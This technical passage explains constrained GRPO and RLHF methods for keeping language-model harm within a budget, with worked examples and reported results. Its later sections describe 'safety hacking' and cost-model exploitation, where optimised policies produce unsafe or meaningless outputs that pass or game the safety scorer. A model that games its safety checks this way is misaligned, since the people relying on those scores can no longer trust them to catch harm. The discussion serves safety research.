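*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. Dropping it saves memory, and the critic is hard to train because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

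GRPO samples a group of G responses to one prompt and standardises their scores R₁ to R_G:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in response i gets the advantage A_i. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

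where |y_i| is the length of response i and r_{i,t} is the probability ratio of its t-th token. The KL penalty is part of the objective, not the reward, so standardising doesn't rescale it. Doubling every score therefore has no effect in GRPO, whereas in PPO-based RLHF it acts like halving β.

DeepSeek used groups of 64 to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school-level problems of GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect.

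### Combining reward and cost before standardising

The obvious way to add a safety budget is to subtract λ times the cost from each response's reward and give GRPO the result. Suppose four responses to a prompt cover every combination of helpful and harmful:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmful | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Helpful, harmless | 2 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
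| Unhelpful, harmful | 0 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| Unhelpful, harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

At λ = 1 the combined scores are 1, 2, −1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.12. At λ = 4 they are −2, 2, −4 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2.24. The denominator doubles, and it divides both the reward and the cost.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the general effect. If Z_R and Z_C are the reward and cost after standardising each separately, and σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score, then

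$$A=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R-\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C$$

In the example, raising λ from 1 to 4 doubles the weight on Z_C, from 0.45 to 0.89, and halves the weight on Z_R, from 0.89 to 0.45. With several constraints, raising one constraint's multiplier also changes the weights on all the other constraints.

Within a single group this does little harm, because the shared denominator leaves the ratio of reward to cost as the Lagrangian sets it. It causes problems when training sums over many groups, each with its own denominator. If all four responses to another prompt are equally helpful, only the cost varies. The combined score is then a constant minus λC, and standardising cancels λ, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 100. If the responses are all harmless or all equally harmful, only the reward varies, and GRPO trains on it at full strength however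 high λ is.

This kind of cancellation probably explains a result from a small test by Girgis and colleagues, in which an agent had to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. When they combined the signals first, even a fixed weight of 0.01 on the lava cost reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. Only reaching the goal earned reward, so the lava cost may have been the only thing that varied in many groups.

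### Standardising each signal first

Girgis and colleagues' remedy is to standardise the reward and the cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards:

$$A=Z_R-\lambda Z_C$$

They also rescale the weights to sum to 1, as PPO-Lagrangian does when it divides by 1 + λ. Without that rescaling, the advantages in the example are 0, 2, −2 and 0 at λ = 1, and −3, 5, −5 and 3 at λ = 4. Quadrupling λ then quadruples the weight on the cost and leaves the weight on the reward unchanged. In a group where only the cost varies, the advantages are −λZ_C, so the multiplier affects them there too.

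On the grid, where violations for lava and for a nearly empty battery were each limited to 1%, this version let both violation rates rise towards their limits and gave steadier results across five runs. Combining first kept both rates near zero even though the multipliers were small, so the agent used little of its violation budget.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes standardising each reward separately in ordinary training with several rewards. With two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, standard GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response earns one reward or both. Standardising separately doubles the advantages when the better response earns both.

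### What the remedy does not preserve

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardisation does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. In the example of four responses, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 assigns 1 to the helpful but harmful response and 0 to the unhelpful but harmless one. Separate standardisation gives both an advantage of 0, because the costs are half as spread out as the rewards and standardising doubles their relative weight. The spreads differ between groups, so the same λ weights cost against reward differently from prompt to prompt.

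Standardising also changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for a yes-or-no reward and large groups, GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's success rate, instead of the average of p. A small change in p therefore has a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)). When a yes-or-no cost is standardised in the same way, a small reduction in the harm rate counts five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

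The multiplier's update still compares the plain average cost with the budget. So if λ settles at a positive value, the average cost equals the budget, but the policy may not have the highest reward the budget allows.

GRPO has other weaknesses. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, point out that standardising inflates tiny differences, so costs of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. It also discards the overall level, so the cost signal is zero whether every response in a group is harmful or none is. An accurate cost critic would give advantages near zero in those groups too. But rare harm is a problem for small groups, because at a harm rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no harmful response.

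Another option is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed in Dr. GRPO. This preserves the Lagrangian's weights. However, Liu and colleagues found that without the division, a model learning to call software tools never learned the required format.

### The driving test

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, using a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes its planned path as text. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any scene with a serious violation. Stage 1 of the benchmark uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which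 the car starts from a poor position.

| Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, combined first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, standardised first | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, combined first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, standardised first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
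| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Standardising before combining helped in every pair. When the researchers combined first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed that target and the progress score kept increasing. This would be expected if many groups had no violations, because GRPO would then train on the reward at full strength.

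All four fixed-weight runs scored below the model they started from. However, the researchers tried only two sets of weights, and the tuned set came much closer when they standardised first.

Constrained GRPO and PPO-Lagrangian each scored higher in one stage, but the scores are reported without error ranges. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer at-fault collisions in both stages, while constrained GRPO stayed on the drivable area more often and made more progress. Constrained GRPO missed all three 99% targets in both stages, and PPO-Lagrangian met only the direction target, and only in stage 1. PPO-Lagrangian may also have been put at a disadvantage by its discount factor of 0.99, which meant that an outcome 200 tokens later counted for only 13% of its value. RLHF normally uses a discount factor of 1.

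### The arithmetic test

The second large test used GSM8K and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. The reward was for short answers. The constraints were the right answer, the right format and a valid whole number, so this test is about quality and not about harm. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets:

| Model size | Target | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, combined first | Constrained GRPO, standardised first |
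|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.604 (347) | 0.629 (297) | 0.640 (247) | 0.712 (293) |
| 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.642 (753) | 0.770 (330) | 0.751 (335) | 0.802 (350) |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.891 (328) | 0.768 (127) | 0.731 (120) | 0.887 (257) |

GDPO standardises each reward separately but uses fixed weights instead of Lagrange multipliers. On the largest model, it cut answers to 127 tokens and lost accuracy, while constrained GRPO's answers were twice as long and its correctness was 12 points higher. This is useful evidence for thresholds over fixed weights, though different weights might have changed GDPO's balance between brevity and correctness.

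Constrained GRPO's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian disappeared at 7 billion parameters, where the two were equally accurate and constrained GRPO's answers were shorter. PPO-Lagrangian's result at 3 billion looks like a failed run. Its answers were more than twice as long as those at either of the other sizes, and only 76% had the right format, compared with 89% for the smallest model. Difficulty training the critic could have caused this, but so could poor settings.

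Girgis and colleagues report that every method met its correctness target on the training problems. They call the drop on the test problems small, but for constrained GRPO it was at least 4 to 10 percentage points. A budget that holds in training may therefore fail on new prompts, even ones from the same source.

*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports a larger gap between critic-free training and PPO-Lagrangian in a control task. A hybrid vehicle had to finish a 3,605-step trip with its battery near a target charge. The critic-free method achieved this in 75.4% of cases, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. A critic has to predict the final charge from thousands of steps away, which favours methods without one. But the critic-free method also ranks trajectories by how well they meet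 the constraint, and it performed worse without the ranking, so removing the critic explains only part of the gap.

### A test on harmful responses

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used constrained GRPO to limit harm directly. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its budgets allowed it to help with up to 10% of harmful requests and refuse up to 10% of harmless ones, as estimated by a second model, the scorer.

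On harmful prompts the reward was 1 − p, where p is the scorer's probability of harm, so reward and cost measured the same thing. Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward gives 1 − (1 + λ)p, and standardising cancels the factor 1 + λ. The multiplier was meant to make harmful prompts count for more than harmless ones, but this cancellation prevented it.

The scorer caused a separate problem. It put the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusals it should have made. Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to labelled training responses. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful answers to about 1,000 adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs:

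| How GRPO scales the scores | No budget | Budget, raw scores | Budget, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines, then standardises | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Standardises each, then combines | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Does not standardise | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Under standard GRPO, the harm multiplier rose above 3 without reducing harm. Both alternatives worked only with corrected scores. The best version refused 4% of 100 harmless test questions, compared with 1.3% for standard GRPO.

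Han also tested a fixed weight equal to the value where the adaptive multiplier settled, a control missing from the 2023 studies of adaptive multipliers. This experiment used another scorer and no standardisation. Harm was 12.2% without a budget, 7.6% with an adaptive multiplier that settled at 1.42, and 12.0% with the weight fixed at 1.42. Fixing the weight at 2, the multiplier's peak, gave 8.1%. Training lasted only 80 steps, so the multiplier's time near its peak may have mattered more than its final value. But these are single runs, and the adaptive method's results ranged from 5.1% to 9.8% across three seeds. A good fixed weight could match the multiplier here, but Han found that weight by running the multiplier first.

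### SafeDojo: constrained GRPO on robots

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate standardisation to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. To avoid real collisions, training happens inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see. One network estimates progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost is the average of this probability over the 16 riskiest steps, with a budget of 0.2.

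A *safe success* means finishing the task without touching the obstacle. The strongest baseline in each test was SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method that does not use a video model:

| Test | SafeDojo | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, obstacle positions as in training | 53.25% | 45.00% |
| Simulation, new obstacle positions | 49.62% | 49.50% |
| Real robot, five tasks with ten trials each | 70% | 36% |

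The advantage disappeared in simulation when the obstacles moved. The real-robot result is striking, but it comes from 50 trials per method, and the two methods differ in much more than their use of GRPO.

Adapting the multiplier, λ, contributed little. On one simulated task, safe success was 48% with an adaptive multiplier and 46% without, while ordinary task success was 60% with it and 68% without. The starting value of λ mattered far more. Safe success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training had only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier's learning rate was 0.05. At the final policy's predicted cost of 0.10, λ falls by only 0.005 per update. Over so short a run, λ behaves much like a fixed weight, so its starting value has to be chosen well.

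The final policy's predicted cost was half the budget, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use. In the first simulation test, SafeDojo completed 64.5% of tasks and 53.25% safely, so the robot touched an obstacle in about one in six of its successes.

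## What harm can an average safety budget still allow?

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 prompts, and any answer with a cost above zero is harmful. Ninety answers have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of +10. The average cost is −0.8, so the chatbot meets a budget of zero even though a tenth of its answers are harmful.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues settled for limiting the average cost of responses instead of the cost of each one, because an expected cost has the same form as the expected reward, which reinforcement learning can optimise. They made the budget adjustable to control how often harmful responses occur, but it does so only indirectly. Ninety answers with a cost of −5 and ten with a cost of +10 average −3.5, which would meet even the budget of −3 that they used in later rounds.

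If a harmful answer costs 1 and a harmless one costs 0, a budget of 0.1 limits harmful answers to 10% overall, but they can all fall on the same kind of prompt. Training uses one multiplier λ for every prompt, so harm concentrates where it earns the most extra reward. With λ = 3.20 and β = 1, the earlier chatbot with two responses picks the harmful one 4% of the time if both have the same reward, and 86% of the time if the harmful one's reward is 5 higher. If 7% of prompts are of the second kind and the rest are of the first, the overall rate is just under 10%.

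Researchers have proposed limiting other quantities. The table gives their values for the 100 answers above, with a limit of zero:

| Quantity | Value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.8 | yes |
| Upper estimate of the average, with 90% confidence | −0.33 | yes |
| Average after raising negative costs to zero | 1 | no |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 10 | no |
| Upper bound on the cost that 10% of answers can reach, from the mean and variance | 10 | no |

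### Penalising each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this cancellation "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, rectifies the cost of each response before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

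If negative costs are set to zero for each answer separately, a harmless answer can't offset a harmful one, however safe it is. The training penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead averages costs over the batch before setting a negative result to zero, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

Peng and colleagues prove that if an opponent chooses λ after seeing the policy, the best policy is the one with the highest KL-penalised reward among those that never give a harmful response. But a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so a finite λ makes harmful responses rarer without eliminating them.

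In practice, λ starts low and grows with the harm in each batch:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda_{\max},\;\lambda+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,C)]\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight never falls, so it needs a cap. The program splits each batch into harmful responses, whose cost is above zero, and harmless ones. PPO then trains on the reward alone for the harmless responses and on a weighted combination of reward and cost for the harmful ones.

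In one experiment, the starting model already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make it any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues also compared finished models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
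| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

In Safe RLHF's result on Llama, the negative costs of safe responses cancelled out the positive costs of unsafe ones. The average cost was almost 7 below zero, yet the same cost model scored 23% of the responses as unsafe.

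RePO caused no measured loss of helpfulness, since the reward rose slightly on both models. SACPO raised Llama's reward more, by 2.90, but left the average cost at 4.12. It is less clear how much of RePO's gain came from rectification. Its weight on cost can't fall, so it probably penalised cost more heavily in general, which is consistent with its lower average costs. Safe RLHF with a stricter budget would have been a useful control.

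### High confidence in the average

A measured average can be within budget by luck. HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guards against this in two stages. During training, it adds a margin to the measured cost:

$$\text{mean}(C)+K(\delta)\,\text{std}(C)\le d$$

A separate test then uses m responses to prompts held back from training:

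$$\text{mean}(C)+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\text{std}(C)}{\sqrt m}\le d$$

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and δ is the acceptable risk of a wrong decision. The training margin K is larger than the test requires, because a long search over policies will find some that look safe by chance. If the trained model fails the test, the program returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep the model they started with.

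Chittepu and colleagues prove that the program has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the budget. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

The test does not prevent cancellation. The chatbot in the opening example passes with 100 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, and more prompts would make it more certain to pass. The training margin gives some protection because a few very harmful answers increase the standard deviation, although unusually safe answers increase it too. With batches of 64 and 4,000 held-out prompts, K would be about 0.69, and the example would exceed the limit by 1.7.

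In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an over-budget model, but its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Every trained model also passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects bad models. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model at each of five budgets. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

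The cost model was trained only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so nothing sets its zero point at the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. High confidence that the average cost is below zero therefore gives little information about how many answers people would call harmful.

GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. The stricter constraint can't explain this, so some other difference probably helped, possibly that HC-RLHF uses RLOO while Safe RLHF normally uses PPO.

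### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where κ is the required improvement and w sets how much each part of the distribution counts. A developer can put all the weight on the worst tenth, for example, or let it rise gradually towards the worst responses.

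If the new policy is no worse than the reference model at any quantile, the constraint guarantees that its weighted average cost is at least κ lower. That condition matters because the constraint counts only improvements. Suppose costs fall by 12 for the safest 90% of responses and rise by 20 for the rest. With equal weights, the left side of the constraint is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies a κ of 10 even though the worst responses have become much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

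They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, using κ = 10 for RAD and a budget of −10 for Safe RLHF, with three runs each. The last column comes from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Weighting | Safe responses (cost model) | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
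| Equal | 92% | similar | 38% / 40% |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | lower | 40% / 32% |
| Worst tenth only | 97% | lower | 29% / 25% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | similar | 28% / 20% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on the first measure, so RAD was safer only when it emphasised the worst responses as a group. All versions of RAD used RLOO instead of PPO, but the equally weighted version did no better than Safe RLHF, so the weighting is a more likely explanation for the gain than the change of algorithm. As designed, the version based only on the worst tenth traded a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's for a lower cost in the tail. On HarmBench, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

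### A bound from the mean and variance

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the probability that the total cost of a trajectory exceeds a level ℓ. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound on that probability for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability is at most ε if

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\;\le\;\ell$$

With ε = 0.02, the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

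Canary extends CPO by predicting how each step changes the mean square of the cost as well as its mean. Like CPO, it takes a recovery step if it can't bring the mean below ℓ within the trust region. If it can meet that limit but not the stricter bound, it gets as close to the stricter bound as it can. Canary also has a version of CPO's worst-case guarantee, but the experiments used a discount factor of 1 for cost, and at that value the guarantee sets no limit.

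The experiments covered three simulated control tasks, with 30 runs per method and ε = 0.02. The table shows the share of trajectories over the limit in the second half of training, with the reward in brackets. For CPO, each trajectory over the limit had a cost of 1, while CVaR-CPO limited the average cost of the worst 2% of trajectories.

| Task | PPO | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
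| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | 69% (1,321) | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| Point robot among hazards | 51% (69.0) | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| Grid with icy squares | 31% (1.0) | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Canary met the 2% target on average in every task, and in at least 87% of individual runs. But on the two robot tasks, it earned about 94% less reward than PPO, and CPO earned 2.5 to 3 times as much as Canary.

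That drawback comes mostly from the inequality, which has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. On the robot tasks, no run ended up satisfying Canary's own constraint, yet violations were mostly well below 2%. Assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse, understating the risk by a factor of 30,000 on one robot task and 2 million on the other.

Canary's bound would be hard for a chatbot to meet too. If costs varied as much as in the opening example, with a standard deviation of 3.6, the average cost would have to be about −25 to guarantee that at most 2% of answers were harmful. A yes-or-no cost avoids such extreme scores, but Canary's estimates are stable only when nonzero costs are common, and a well-trained chatbot rarely gives harmful answers.

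### Errors in the cost model

Canary's simulators supply the true cost, but a chatbot's cost is a score estimated by a trained model. All the other methods above depend on the accuracy of that estimate. For example, HC-RLHF's 90% confidence applies to the average score, not the amount of harm.

RePO is especially sensitive to cost-model errors near zero. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a score of −1, RePO applies no penalty to it, whereas training under a limit on the average would still tend to lower its score. False alarms can push a chatbot towards refusing harmless requests. In an example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a harmless answer about a jailbreak scene in a book as unsafe.

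Results from Peng and colleagues suggest how large the errors might be. The cost model rated 91% of the answers from Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca-7B as safe, while GPT-4 rated 51% as safe. However, GPT-4 judged answers to mostly different prompts, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

### Policies that exploit the errors

Even a rare error can become common among the responses a program selects for high reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a program that generates N responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe.

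Suppose 1% of generated responses are unsafe but pass the safety model and score higher than any safe response. The program returns one of these whenever the N responses include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. However small the safety model's average error is, a large enough N can still make an unsafe result likely. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that harm rose with N mainly because unsafe responses became more likely to outrank all the safe ones.

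Their analysis concerns choosing among finished responses, but RLHF training has a similar effect. If the unsafe 1% of responses score 0.5 higher than the rest and β is 0.1, they become 60% of all responses under the optimal policy. No value of λ prevents this if the cost model gives them the same cost as the safe responses.

Limiting drift does help. Let κ now stand for the unsafe share of the responses that pass the safety model, and let χ² measure how far the final policy departs from the original distribution of those responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that the final unsafe share is at most

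$$\kappa+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

With κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the bound is 11%. A smaller χ² brings it closer to 1% but never below, because only a better safety model can remove the unsafe responses that pass.

Training can also exploit the cost model by finding text that gets a low cost for reasons unrelated to safety. Peng and colleagues adjusted the scales of their reward and cost terms to stop models from writing meaningless text that scored well. A limit on the average cost strengthens the incentive to exploit the cost model, because lowering a safe answer's cost further leaves more room for harm in other answers. RePO removes that incentive by ignoring costs below zero.

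### Prompts unlike those used in training

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee can fail if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. Their inference-time method, which calculates λ from a sample of prompts, has the same weakness.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied Safe RLHF to two models that already had safety training. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that led to harmful answers, before and after:

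| Test | Llama 3 8B: before | After | Qwen2.5 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (same source as the training data) | 3.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 41.3 | 13.8 | 32.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.0 | 16.3 | 3.0 | 25.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 44.8 | 41.9 | 38.0 |

The increase was small on familiar prompts and much larger on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Budgeting for the average may have contributed, because a model that starts well below its budget has a low λ, so training can weaken its existing refusals. But the runs also damaged other abilities, with Llama's accuracy on the school-level mathematics problems of GSM8K falling from 75% to 52%. This suggests that the training settings suited these models badly. Niu and colleagues were also testing a rival method.

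Unfamiliar prompts did not cause the same failure in the RAD experiments. The starting model in those experiments had no safety training beyond its original release, and the cost model rated only 55% of its answers safe. On HarmBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated Safe RLHF's answers less harmful than the starting model's in 68% of cases and more harmful in 12%. Developers can rerun a held-out test such as HC-RLHF's whenever their users' prompts change, but they would also need new human labels to check that the cost model still detects harm in the answers.
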